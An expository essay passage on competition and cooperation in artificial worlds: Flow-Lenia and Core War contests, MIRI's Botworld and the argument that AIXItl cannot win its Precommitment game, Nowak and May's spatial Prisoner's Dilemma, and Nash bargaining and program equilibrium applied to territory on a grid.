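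In Flow-Lenia, a creature owns the cells that have its parameters, and it takes a cell by moving more matter into it than its rival does. The system has no separate attack and defence values. In the basic version, the total amount of matter never changes, so a creature can grow only by converting matter from others. Plantec and colleagues chose this takeover rule because it makes creatures compete, whereas averaging the parameters would have produced a new mixture at every contact. They also point out that too much defence is risky, because a random mutation can more easily wipe out a species that never expands.

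Plantec and colleagues started their simulations with 64 creatures and ran them for 500,000 steps, with five runs for each setting. Occasionally, a mutation changed the parameters in a 10-by-10 patch of cells. They tracked how much matter each set of parameters controlled, and counted every distinct set as a species. Some species took over from others, and the number of species rose quickly and then levelled off. The number of species increased with the mutation rate, but less than proportionally.

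Plantec and colleagues take this as a sign of competition, because without competition the number of species should rise in proportion to the mutation rate. The result does suggest that species displace one another, but it doesn't show that the survivors were stronger. On a grid of limited size, the same result could occur even if every species were equally strong, because some would still lose all their matter by chance.

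They also tried a version in which matter decays and creatures must find food. They expected scarcity to increase evolutionary activity, which they measured by how much species increased their share of the matter. Measured activity increased, but so did the bias in the measure, because the total amount of matter was no longer fixed. After they corrected for this, average activity was lower than in the basic version.

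It is also hard to say who is fighting whom. Two sets of parameters that differ by a tiny amount count as separate species even if they behave identically. Plantec and colleagues also often saw a stable structure that looked like one creature but contained several species. If one species replaces another inside such a structure, the species count would show a conquest, but the event might be closer to a change of tissue within a single creature.

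### How much strategy these fights contain

Of the three Core War strategies, only scanning depends on information about the opponent, and it yields very little. One explanation is that instructions can reach distant memory so quickly that closer study isn't worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports this. A bomber can run a loop of three instructions that adds 4 to an address, copies a DAT to that address and jumps back to the start. Hitting every fourth cell in the core takes 2,000 bombs, or 6,000 turns, and is enough to hit any opponent that occupies four cells in a row. A battle in Digital Red Queen can last 80,000 steps. Looking at every fourth cell would take about as long as bombing them. A comparison instruction can check two cells at once, so a quick search may be worthwhile, but a warrior that stopped to analyse what it found would give its opponent more time to attack.

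The proposed remedy is to limit how far an instruction can write, or to make distant writes take longer. If instructions could write at most 100 cells in either direction, only attackers within the surrounding 200 or so cells, one fortieth of the core, could hit a short warrior. The warrior could watch that area and use the rest of its time for something else. Starting the warriors much further apart, or restricting what can pass between them, would have a similar effect.

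However, a warrior gets warning of an attack only if it can read further away than its opponent can write. A speed limit alone doesn't guarantee this. In Life, a machine gets no warning of a glider approaching through empty space, because no signal can outrun the glider along its diagonal. Core War could give warriors time to respond by allowing long-range reading but limiting how far they can write.

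Tierra is some evidence that limiting range can prolong an arms race. It lets creatures write only to their own blocks and limits how far they can search, and they developed a longer series of responses to one another than the bombing and scanning of Core War. But Tierra also differs from Core War in its language, its reaper and its inherited mutations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range. Running Digital Red Queen in cores with different limits on range would be a better test.

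Even in Tierra, the creatures respond to one another without reasoning. The hyper-parasite defeats parasites by measuring itself, which it would also do if there were no parasites. In Digital Red Queen, the search adapts warriors to their opponents between battles, when it writes the next warrior. The networks in Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata adapt during the fight, but the training procedure that changes their weights is outside the grid.

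Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the embedding of a warrior's source code, how many human-written warriors it would beat or tie with. The model accounted for about 46% of the variation, even though small changes to the code can reverse the result of a battle. A warrior starts with at most 100 instructions, so it would struggle to make this kind of prediction about its opponent.

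Better information could also help a warrior fight a duel, but even a perfect understanding of its opponent would not let it offer a deal that benefits both. In Digital Red Queen, the two scores add up to 2 as long as at least one warrior is still running, so each side can gain only what the other loses.

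## Commitment between agents that can read each other's code

Two agents that would both profit from a trade need a reason to trust each other. If each could read the other's program, an agent could offer its own code as proof of what it will do. Core War warriors can read one another's code, but they have nothing to trade. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built Botworld, a grid world in which robots can inspect one another's programs and gain by cooperating.

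### Squares, robots and registers

Botworld is a grid of squares and impassable walls. A square can hold any number of robots and items, and its next contents depend only on what it and its eight neighbours contain now. Each robot has four parts:

- a frame, whose strength limits how much the robot can carry
- an inventory of items
- a processor, whose speed is the number of instructions it runs per step
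- a memory made up of registers, each with a fixed capacity

Items include cargo, shields and spare robot parts. When the game ends, each player scores the value of everything carried by robots in their home square, even robots that belong to a rival.

A robot can move, lift an item, drop an item, inspect a robot, destroy a robot, build a robot or pass. The code that Soares (2014) published as *Illiterate Botworld* handles each step in this order:

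1. It takes a command from each robot's output register and empties the register.
2. It settles conflicts. If two robots reach for the same item, for example, neither gets it.
3. It carries out the commands, which may move, build or destroy robots.
4. It writes a report of what happened on the square into each robot's input register.
5. It runs the processor of each surviving robot, which should leave a command in the output register for the next step.

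Programs are made from four instructions, which empty a register, join the contents of two registers, split the contents of one, or copy one register to another if a third is empty. The processor deletes each instruction from the program register when executing it. To keep running, a program therefore has to keep copying new code into that register, so robots routinely rewrite their own programs. This is risky because the rules erase a robot's entire memory if its program tries to put more into a register than the register can hold.

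MIRI's *Botworld* page calls this world a cellular automaton, and its rule is local, like Life's. But a square can hold any number of objects, so it has infinitely many possible states, and the robots' programs run on processors instead of in the cells. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this leaves a boundary between agent and world, but it matters to them that other robots can break it. They also tried to choose rules that a lower-level world such as Life could implement.

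### Inspecting, destroying and rebuilding

Robots on the same square can see one another's frames and inventories, but not their processors or memories. A successful inspection reveals the target's processor speed and the contents of its registers. The other robots on the square learn that an inspection took place, but not what it found. The inspector loses whatever doesn't fit into its own input register, so a robot with little memory can read only the beginning of a large program.

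The destroy command breaks a robot into its frame, processor and registers, erases the registers, and leaves the parts on the square along with anything it was carrying. On the next step, another robot can build a new one from these parts and give it any program that fits. A robot can therefore rebuild an enemy as an ally in two steps, but it can't edit the code of a robot that is still working.

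A robot that moves to another square escapes both inspection and attack. Shields also protect against both. Each attempt to inspect or attack uses up one shield, and attempts succeed only if they outnumber the target's shields in a single step, so one shield stops one attacker but not two at once. If two unshielded robots attack each other in the same step, both break up, because all commands take effect before any robot is removed.

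### A Prisoner's Dilemma made of cargo

*Exploring Botworld* lists four games added in version 1.1 of Botworld. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma with two squares, each the home of one player and the starting place of that player's robot. Each robot holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either moves to the other square or stays.

If the right robot moves and the left robot stays, both end up in the left player's home. The left player scores $1 for its own item and $2 for the visitor's, and the right player, whose home is empty, scores nothing. If both robots move, each home contains only the visitor's item, so each player scores $2. If both stay, each player scores $1. The table gives the left player's score first.

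| | Right robot moves | Right robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot moves** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Left robot stays** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Moving is the cooperative choice, but staying earns $1 more whatever the other robot does. Reading code doesn't help here, because an inspection takes a whole step and works only within one square.

The Stag Hunt has two player robots, two unshielded "hares" that each hold a low-value item, and a "stag" that holds two high-value items and has one shield. Each player robot has time for only one attack before it must carry an item home, so the two get the stag's items only if they attack it together.

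### Trading $1 for $100

The Precommitment game gives a robot enough time to show what it will do. The game again has two squares, but it lasts five steps. The left square is the player's home. Rob, whose program the player writes, starts in the left square with cargo worth $1. Omega, whose program is part of the game, starts in the right square with cargo worth $100 and enough shields to survive anything Rob can do in five steps. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if Rob will drop its own on the same step.

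Omega could try to find out by simulating Rob, but it is a simple machine with only four states, and Rob's program may be enormous. Instead, it looks at the first eight of Rob's registers, which must look like this:

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program now running, which must lead to register 6 through the wait loop |
| 1 | Rob's latest input |
| 2 | Rob's output, which the rules have just emptied |
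| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command "Drop 0", which drops the first item in the inventory |
| 5 | A wait loop: if register 2 is empty, run register 6; otherwise repeat |
| 6 | Copy register 4 into register 2, then run register 7 |
| 7 | Another wait loop, which may run any code once register 2 is empty |

Anyone who reads these registers can see that Rob's next command will be to drop its cargo. Register 2 is empty, so the wait loop ends, register 6 puts "Drop 0" in the output, and register 7 prevents Rob from doing anything else until the rules have collected the command. Omega's test rejects many robots that would have dropped their cargo. Soares designed it that way because Omega wants above all to avoid trusting a robot that wouldn't drop its cargo.

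The trade then goes as follows:

| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right, then arranges its registers | Waits |
| 2 | Passes | Inspects Rob and finds the registers in order |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 cargo | Lifts the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Moves left, into the player's home | Has nothing left to do |

Rob has precommitted, meaning it has changed itself in a way that Omega can check and that fixes a later action. The commitment covers a single command. Omega ignores every register after the first eight, so Rob can store a much larger program there, become simple and predictable for one step, and then reload the larger program.

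This works partly because inspecting a robot in Botworld always reveals its true memory, and no third robot can edit that memory before the promised action. Neither would be guaranteed in Life, where probing a partner's cells could alter them and a stray glider could change the code after the inspection.

### Why AIXItl never gets the $100

MIRI's code includes a small program that wins the game. Soares asks whether AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, could learn to win it too. AIXItl runs on Rob's processor and uses the input and output registers as its input and output channels. It has to learn the rules by playing, so the game repeats for as long as necessary, and Rob's registers carry over between rounds. AIXItl's reward is the player's score.

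The argument that it must fail has six steps:

1. AIXItl affects the world only through the commands it writes in the output register, and it runs the same program at every step.
2. Omega drops its cargo only if Rob's first eight registers already fix the next command, whatever the rest of Rob's memory contains.
3. While Rob runs AIXItl, its next command depends on AIXItl's calculations, so its registers never pass the test.
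4. Omega therefore never drops its cargo, and AIXItl never scores more than $1 in a round.
5. A much smaller program scores $100.
6. Therefore, among agents that run inside the world, AIXItl is not the best possible for its size and speed.

This argument holds however large AIXItl is and however long it trains. AIXItl could work out Omega's rule perfectly and still lose, because no command lets a robot rearrange its own registers. The build command does let a robot choose the starting memory of a new robot. In a longer game with spare parts, AIXItl might therefore build a helper with the required program, which would pass the test and carry out the trade.

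Soares challenges the assumption that copying the best program's commands is as good as being that program. This holds for dualist agents, which affect the world only through their output channels, but it need not hold once others can read an agent's code. Omega pays Rob for running a certain kind of program, so an agent that only imitates the program's commands gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI and the reflective-oracle agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions, but they would fail in the same way if they controlled only the output register.

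A commenter on Soares's argument pointed out that the last step needs a qualification. AIXItl was originally guaranteed to do at least as well as any program, within limits on size and speed, whose performance it could *prove* to be good. That is weaker than being the best of all programs within those limits, though a shortage of proofs is not what causes the failure in Botworld.

### When thinking gives the agent away

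Soares accepts that few situations in real life would require anyone to arrange eight registers, and offers a second game that depends on something more ordinary, the heat that computers give off. In HeatingUp, Rob chooses to cooperate or exploit, and Omega chooses to cooperate or defect. Rob can exploit Omega only after a long calculation. Rob's payoff comes first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
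|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Omega can measure Rob's temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up. An agent that knows this should cooperate without working out how to exploit Omega, and so earn 2. AIXItl can't do this because it runs through a vast number of programs before every action, so it is hot even when it is about to cooperate, and it earns 1.

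Botworld has no temperature, so HeatingUp is a thought experiment and not one of its games. A commenter suggested that Rob could get round the problem by running hot all the time, so that its temperature told Omega nothing. Suppose the game repeats and Rob exploits with probability *p*. Omega's expected payoffs are then

$$\text{cooperate: } 2(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1$$

An Omega that wanted the higher payoff would cooperate as long as *p* was below one half. Rob would then average 2 + *p*, more than the 2 it gets by staying cool. Soares replies that in HeatingUp, Omega has already committed to defecting against a hot opponent. That is true of the game as Soares defines it, but it means AIXItl loses points for being hot only because Omega follows a fixed rule. Against an Omega that judged Rob by its record, a hot machine that usually cooperated could do well.

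### Whether the game is rigged

A designer can make any agent fail by writing a game that punishes that agent specifically, so one failure might show very little. Soares agrees but denies that this applies to Omega's test, which doesn't refer to AIXItl. Any robot passes if its first eight registers are in order, whatever the rest of its memory contains. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier imagined a robot that rewards another only for running the program "do nothing ever", which is much closer to singling out one agent. Soares's reply seems right. AIXItl loses because it can't change its own program, and any other agent with that limitation would lose too.

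A related complaint, and a harder one to answer, is that the winning program was written by hand. One commenter argued that its real advantage over AIXItl is that its author knew the rules. Soares agrees that it is a fixed strategy and hardly a rational agent. A fair comparison would need a general learner that discovers what Omega wants and then rearranges itself, and Soares doesn't provide one.

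Such a learner might have to work out the test by trial and error. Soares expects it to benefit from reading Omega's code, but in the published rules a shield blocks inspections as well as attacks. Experimenting with its own registers would be dangerous, because one mistake could erase its memory, and the damage would carry over into every later round. The game therefore proves that AIXItl can't win as Soares set it up, but not that another learning agent could.

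Another commenter pointed out that people would also lose, since they can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands or stop them giving off heat. Soares answers that an *ideal* agent should still be able to win, whatever people can do. People also have cruder ways to commit themselves. A reader mentioned that someone could take a sedative, and others could check that it had reduced her ability to scheme.

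### Whether AIXI could learn from its failures

AIXI discards every hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction. In a discussion of a similar game, a commenter argued that AIXI would learn from failure, because only hypotheses that took its own machine into account would survive. Learning from failure doesn't help in the Precommitment game, because AIXItl lacks a necessary command even if its beliefs are correct.

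The objection does somewhat weaken a broader claim, that AIXI can't reason about changes to itself at all. Another commenter noted that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where, after a certain moment, some other program's output takes effect instead of its own. AIXI could then treat self-modification as handing control to a successor. But it would need to take such a hypothesis seriously before making the change, and the best evidence for it would come only afterwards. Some bad changes are also permanent, and the commenters agreed that AIXI's guarantees assume it can recover from its mistakes. None of them had a simple solution.

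Learning more might even make matters worse. *AIXI and Existential Despair* predicts that a physical approximation of AIXI would come to doubt that its decisions affect the world, and would then behave erratically. If the physics of its computer explained everything it did, its choice would seem to make no difference, so every action would look equally good.

### Connecting the output to the code

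The obvious fix is to let AIXItl write to its own program register. Soares replies that the machine would then be AIXItl only until its first action. The theorems about AIXItl, such as the one that its predictions improve with experience, wouldn't apply to whatever program it became, which might not even have a model of the world. A commenter who otherwise disagreed with Soares also expected such a machine to replace itself with something useless, because it would start with no knowledge of how its own code worked.

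Another reader proposed a safer design, which puts AIXItl inside a protective wrapper:

1. The wrapper shows AIXItl the robot's current memory.
2. AIXItl's action is to write a whole program, in a language whose programs always finish.
3. The wrapper saves a backup of AIXItl where that program can't reach it.
4. The robot runs the program and then reloads the backup.

This design seems able to win the Precommitment game. The backup can go in the registers that Omega ignores, and register 7 can end by reloading it. Rearranging the first eight registers is now an ordinary action for AIXItl, and it could learn that doing so leads to $100. So the claim that AIXItl can never win depends on Soares's choice to connect it only to the output register. Soares concedes that some variant could probably be made to work, but thinks it would be simpler to study self-modification with a model designed for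 that purpose.

The wrapper still leaves a boundary, because AIXItl can now change everything except its backup. A stricter Omega could defeat it by requiring all the other registers to be empty. The wrapped AIXItl couldn't meet that demand, although an agent that cared only about the money could do so by permanently replacing itself with a short program that completes the trade. The reader who proposed the wrapper also admits that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that something in the world might interfere with the backup.

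Soares's conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. Whoever puts AIXItl into a world must decide which parts of the robot count as its output, and the theory of AIXItl includes no guidance on how to choose them. Some choices make the game impossible to win, and making a better choice requires knowing in advance what other agents will inspect.

One commenter objected to calling any of this a failure. Some nuclear reactors slow down as they heat up, which makes them safer, and an agent that can't rewrite itself might likewise be safer than one that can. That could be a good reason to build such an agent, but it doesn't make AIXItl the best player of these games.

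### What Botworld was for

Readers of the first announcement compared Botworld to Core War and suggested programming contests with prizes. *Exploring Botworld* rejects this idea. Botworld was meant to help people reason about theories of agents by giving them small, exact examples of awkward situations, such as an agent having its code read or being spread across several machines. MIRI's researchers planned to describe complex agents playing simple games, and did not intend to make Botworld more than an explanatory tool.

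The Precommitment game shows the value of this approach. People had argued at length about the vague complaint that "AIXI can't modify itself." Once the game provided numbered registers and a test that anyone could run, a critic could propose a specific wrapper and others could check whether it would pass. AIXItl itself is far too slow to run on any real computer, so its failure in the game was deduced from the rules, not observed in an experiment.

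Botworld would also be awkward to use for experiments with sophisticated agents. A robot that reasoned about the world would need a description of Botworld's rules in its registers, and Soares and Fallenstein warn that writing this description with the four basic instructions is difficult. For some problems, they suggest replacing the robots' language with a more convenient one. Version 1.1 made programming easier by letting people refer to registers by name, but it still compiled programs into the same four instructions.

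At least one later project used Botworld, again as an exact specification. Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a $36,750 grant for Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge and later a co-author of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. The aim was to let an agent modify itself only when it could trust the result. Kumar's slides for the project describe this as a balance between too little self-trust and too much, which is the same difficulty that the procrastination paradox raises. The slides list Botworld under "Implementation", along with a version of it in HOL, a formal logic that lets a computer check proofs. Botworld seems to have had little other use, and apparently no published experiments had robots learn or evolve in it.

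## Cooperation and bargaining on a grid

Rob and Omega have only one possible deal in Botworld, $1 for $100, so they never have to settle how to share the gain. Most conflicts over territory could end in many different deals, and the two sides would prefer different ones. People have studied games on grids since long before Botworld, but they have learned much more about cooperation than about how two sides choose among possible deals.

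If two patterns share a grid without destroying each other, there are several possible reasons:

- **Cooperation** is behaviour that benefits another.
- **Coordination** is choosing actions that fit together, as when two machines send gliders through the same gap at different times. Neither has to give anything up.
- **Stalemate** is a balance of force. The border between two neural networks in a contested grid may stay still because both push equally hard.
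- **Bargaining** is choosing among possible agreements by reference to what each side would get without one. That fallback is the disagreement point.

A picture of a quiet border fits all four, so an observer needs some way to tell them apart.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in every cell

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma that is itself a cellular automaton. Every cell in a square grid is either a cooperator or a defector. At each step it plays one round against each of its eight neighbours and, in one version of the game, against itself. It adds up its payoffs from these rounds:

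| | Other cell cooperates | Other cell defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cell cooperates** | 1 | 0 |
| **Cell defects** | *b* | 0 |

The number *b*, which is greater than 1, measures the temptation to defect. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector scores less than a defector who meets another defector. Here both score 0, so *b* is the only payoff that varies. After scoring, all cells update at once, and each copies the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself.

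A cell's next state depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend on the states of their own neighbours, so the next state depends on 25 cells in all. Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021) note in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* that the rule is therefore a table with 2²⁵ entries, about 34 million. The table contains only cooperators and defectors, with no payoffs.

A cooperator gains one extra point from playing against itself, and a defector gains nothing, so this version favours cooperators. Nowak and Sigmund (1999) say in *Games on Grids* that the main results don't depend on this detail, although it shifts the exact thresholds.

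### How one defector spreads

Suppose a grid contains a single defector. It exploits eight cooperators and scores 8*b*. Each of its neighbours scores 8, seven points from other cooperators and one from itself. Cooperators further away score 9, and every neighbour of the defector also has at least one of these beside it. So the defector takes over all eight neighbours if

$$8b > 9, \quad \text{that is, } b > 1.125$$

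The result is a three-by-three block of defectors. Below are the scores of the cells in and around it, with asterisks for defectors:

```
9    9    9     9     9     9    9
9    8    7     6     7     8    9
9    7    5b*   3b*   5b*   7    9
9    6    3b*   0*    3b*   6    9
9    7    5b*   3b*   5b*   7    9
9    8    7     6     7     8    9
9    9    9     9     9     9    9
```

The original defector, in the centre, now scores nothing because it has only defectors around it. The best-placed defectors are at the corners, where each touches five cooperators. Every cooperator next to the block touches one of these corners and also a cooperator with 9 points. The block therefore grows to five by five if

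$$5b > 9, \quad \text{that is, } b > 1.8$$

At lower values of *b*, the same scores determine whether the block survives:

| Temptation *b* | What happens to a single defector |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.125 | It stays a single defector |
| 1.125 to 1.4 | It grows to a block of nine, shrinks back to one, and repeats |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | It grows to nine, shrinks to a cross of five, then to one, and repeats |
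| 1.6 to 1.8 | It grows to a block of nine, which never changes |
| Above 1.8 | It keeps spreading |

In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) works through the same cases without self-interaction. The distant cooperators then score 8 instead of 9, so a defector spreads when *b* is above 1, and the block of nine grows when *b* is above 1.6.

### Why about a third of the cells cooperate

Defectors do less well along a straight border than at a corner. A defector on a straight border touches three cooperators and scores 3*b*. The cooperator facing it touches five other cooperators and scores 6, counting its own point, so cooperators advance along straight borders when *b* is below 2. Defectors advance at corners when *b* is above 1.8.

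When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, both cooperators and defectors can advance. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up, and new ones form from the pieces. The grid doesn't settle in any practical length of time, but from most starting grids the share of cooperators does. Nowak and Sigmund give this share as 0.3178, and Antonov and colleagues give it as roughly 12 ln 2 − 8, which is the same to four decimal places. If cells don't play against themselves, the corresponding range of *b* is 1.6 to 1.67, and the share is about 30%. For most other values of *b*, the final share depends on the starting grid.

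Cooperators would die out in a well-mixed population, where everyone meets at random. On the grid they survive in clusters. A lone cooperator among defectors disappears in one step, but in a two-by-two block each cooperator scores 4, including the point it gets from playing itself. The surrounding defectors score at most 2*b*, so the block grows if *b* is below 2.

Some clusters move. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that travels through a field of defectors much as a glider travels through Life. If two walkers collide, they can set off an expansion of cooperators in all directions. Whether a walker counts as cooperative depends on whether we treat the cell or the whole pattern as the agent, because its cells cooperate with one another but the walker as a whole doesn't help any other pattern.

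### Updating one cell at a time

In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that most natural populations have no global clock. They repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments on a 99-by-99 grid with one defector in the centre. When all cells updated together, the grid developed an intricate symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors. When cells updated one at a time in random order, every cell was a defector within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any starting grid with at least one defector.

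The scores explain much of the difference. With *b* = 1.85 and a straight border, the defectors along the border score 5.55 and the cooperators facing them score 6, so under Nowak and May's rule the whole row of defectors becomes cooperative at once and the border stays straight. If only one defector in the row changes, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators instead of three, and their scores rise to 7.4. No cooperator next to the new cooperator scores more than 7, so the new cooperator soon changes back. The cooperators therefore can't advance one cell at a time, but the defectors can still spread from corners.

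Nowak and Sigmund replied that this happens only in a limited range of cases. Nowak and others found large ranges of payoffs in which cooperators survive under either kind of updating. In one of Nowak's examples, with *b* = 1.59 and cells updating one at a time, a block of nine cooperators invades a world of defectors.

However, cooperation becomes fragile if copying is also random. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a grid where each cell has four neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour with a lower score. At one moderate level of this noise, cooperators die out once *b* passes about 1.07. They also die out at any *b* above 1 if the noise is almost zero or very high, so a moderate amount of noise helps them. Cooperators can disappear even while their average score is higher than the defectors', because only the scores at the border determine which side spreads.

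So clusters can protect cooperators without a global clock, but the 32% figure and the symmetrical patterns depend on one. This dependence matters more if the model is supposed to explain cooperation among animals than if it describes patterns in a world like Life, where simultaneous updating is part of the physics.

### What the cells are not doing

The payoffs in Nowak and May's model are written into the rule. In Life, by contrast, the gain from an attack would depend on what the collision did to both patterns. A defector in Nowak and May's model gains *b* from each neighboring cooperator, and every value of *b* between 1.8 and 2 gives the same automaton. This is because scores affect the grid only through comparisons such as 5*b* against 9, and none of these comparisons changes its result within that range.

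Each cell also holds only one bit and has no memory. It can't make an offer, treat two neighbours differently, or predict what a neighbour will do. "Cooperator" is the name of one of the two states, and a cell enters that state by copying a neighbour.

Nowak and Sigmund describe several richer versions. In simulations by Lindgren and Nordahl, neighbours play repeatedly and make a mistake in one move out of a hundred. When strategies can depend on both players' previous moves, a strategy called Pavlov dominates for more than half of the payoff values studied. It repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In another study, neighbours can either escalate a conflict or only display. Retaliator, which escalates only if its opponent does, usually wins. This works somewhat like a threat, but the response is fixed and comes with no terms.

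Feldman and Nagel gave payoffs a more direct effect by having players save what they earn and pay a fee to stay in the game. A wealthier neighbour replaces any player whose savings run out. Savings give each player something to lose, though the rule still sets the payoff for every move.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a way to predict which agreement two reasonable parties would reach. Let *F* be the set of possible agreements, each written as a pair of payoffs (*u*₁, *u*₂), and let (*d*₁, *d*₂) be the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of gains:

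$$\max_{(u_1, u_2) \in F} (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2), \qquad u_1 \geq d_1, \; u_2 \geq d_2$$

Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions. No other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The solution treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike. Measuring a payoff in different units doesn't change it, and neither does removing agreements that weren't chosen.

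Here is an invented example. Two patterns, *A* and *B*, can divide 100 cells between them, and each wants as many as possible. A fight would leave *A* with 40 cells and *B* with 20, and the other 40 would fill with ash. If *A* gets *x* cells in a deal, *B* gets 100 − *x*, and the product of their gains is

$$(x - 40)(80 - x)$$

An equal split gives 10 × 30 = 300, and so does a split of 70 and 30. The largest product is 20 × 20 = 400, when *A* gets 60 cells and *B* gets 40. Each side gains 20 cells compared with fighting. As long as there is something to gain from a deal, the general formula for *A*'s share is

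$$x = \frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

If *A* could keep ten more cells in a fight, it would get five more in the deal. If both sides could keep the same number of extra cells, the division wouldn't change. Both sides can gain from a deal only because a fight would destroy cells.

### What a bargaining test must contain

The example depends on four things that a simulation would have to supply:

- **A measurable disagreement point.** In a deterministic world, the experimenter can run the same starting grid again with communication blocked, and count what each side holds after a fixed number of steps. If tiny differences change the result, the experimenter can average over many runs.
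- **Several possible agreements.** They must favour the two sides differently, or there is nothing to bargain over.
- **A signal.** At least one side must be able to convey an offer, or let the other read its plans, before the fight decides the matter.
- **A means of holding to the deal.** Without one, the stronger side could accept 60 cells and then attack for the rest.

The decisive check is to change the disagreement point and see whether the division moves. In the example, Nash's theory predicts different divisions from a simple rule that shares the cells in proportion to fighting strength:

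| What a fight would leave *A* and *B* | Nash solution | In proportion to strength |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 60 and 40 | 67 and 33 |
| 20 and 10 | 55 and 45 | 67 and 33 |
| 20 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 20 and 40 | 40 and 60 | 33 and 67 |

Either result would be evidence of bargaining, because the Nash solution is one theory of where the division should fall and real bargainers might use another. If the division stayed at 60 and 40 in every row, however, the two patterns' fallbacks would not be affecting it.

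The check can also give a false positive. If an experimenter makes *A* stronger and the border then moves towards *B*, *A* may have pushed it there. The experimenter should therefore change only what would happen in a fight. For example, *A* might have a reserve of gliders behind a barrier that opens only when *B* attacks. If the border moves while the barrier stays shut, force can't explain it. As a control, the experimenter could add the reserve but hide it from both sides, in which case the border should stay where it was.

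Evolution could cause a different kind of error. If a population evolves in a world where fights always end at 40 and 20, its members might come to divide every territory 60 to 40 by a fixed routine, without representing a fight. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to test them with fight outcomes that never occurred during evolution.

### Deals between readable programs

Holding to a deal is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, and the theory of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz set out in 2004, describes one way to do it. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such program is:

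```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The program can refer to its own text the way a quine does. With the payoffs from the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

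This program is brittle, because one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. Meulemans and colleagues list later work by Barasz, Critch, Oesterheld and others in which players can also read one another's code. Some of the programs in that work cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, even if the two texts differ.

The same device would work for dividing territory. Two patterns could each run a program that accepts a 60–40 split if the other's text matches its own, and fights otherwise. A program that specified 45–55 would work just as well. With fallbacks of 40 and 20, both sides would do better than fighting under any of 39 whole-number splits, from 41–59 to 79–21, and each of these is a program equilibrium. The theory therefore explains how a deal could hold, but not which deal the two sides would choose. If one designer wrote 60–40 and the other wrote 65–35,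 their programs would fight because the texts would not match.

The theory also assumes that each player reads the code that will actually run. Botworld guarantees this for one command, but Life doesn't guarantee it.

### How near existing worlds come

The closest match to dividing a resource on a grid is a game in which neighbours each demand part of a dollar. *Split the dollar with neighbors*, a teaching page based on a book by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, explains the rules. If the two demands add up to no more than a dollar, as with 80 and 10 cents, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, as with 60 and 70 cents, both get nothing.

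*Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) compared two versions of a bargaining game. The population almost always reached an equal division, and did so very quickly, when players on a grid imitated their neighbours, but it reached one only sometimes when players met strangers.

A simple example suggests why equal division spreads. Each cell demands 40, 50 or 60 cents from each of its eight neighbours, then copies the highest scorer. On a straight border between cells that demand 50 and cells that demand 60, a cell that demands 50 earns 250 cents from the five neighbours like it. A cell that demands 60 earns nothing, because its demand is too high for every neighbour. On a border between cells that demand 50 and cells that demand 40, the scores are 400 and 320 cents, so equal division spreads there too. A lone cell that demands 60 among cells that demand 40 earns the most,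 480 cents, but once its neighbours copy it, the cells that demand 60 earn nothing from one another.

This game has many possible agreements and a clear disagreement point of zero for both sides. It needs no enforcement, because the rule pays out compatible demands automatically. But the cells exchange no offers before making demands, and an equal division can't show that they took the disagreement point into account, because the Nash solution is 50 and 50 whether a failed deal pays each side nothing or 20 cents.

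The decisive check requires unequal fallbacks, but the cells are interchangeable. An experimenter could mark half of them as type *A*, with a fallback of 40 cents, and half as type *B*, with a fallback of 20 cents, and let each cell copy only cells of its own type. The result would show whether fallbacks affect which demands spread. It still wouldn't show that any cell had considered its fallback, since the cells would only be copying high-scoring cells.

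*Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (Chen, Belmonte and Griffin, 2020) comes nearer to making the fallback part of the world. It models the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The players have stores of food or money, pay a cost of living, and can reproduce or die. As the title indicates, the cost of living influences how fair the divisions are. This link between survival and bargaining is promising, but varying the cost of living is not the check described above, because a cost that falls on everyone alike doesn't give one side a better fallback than the other.

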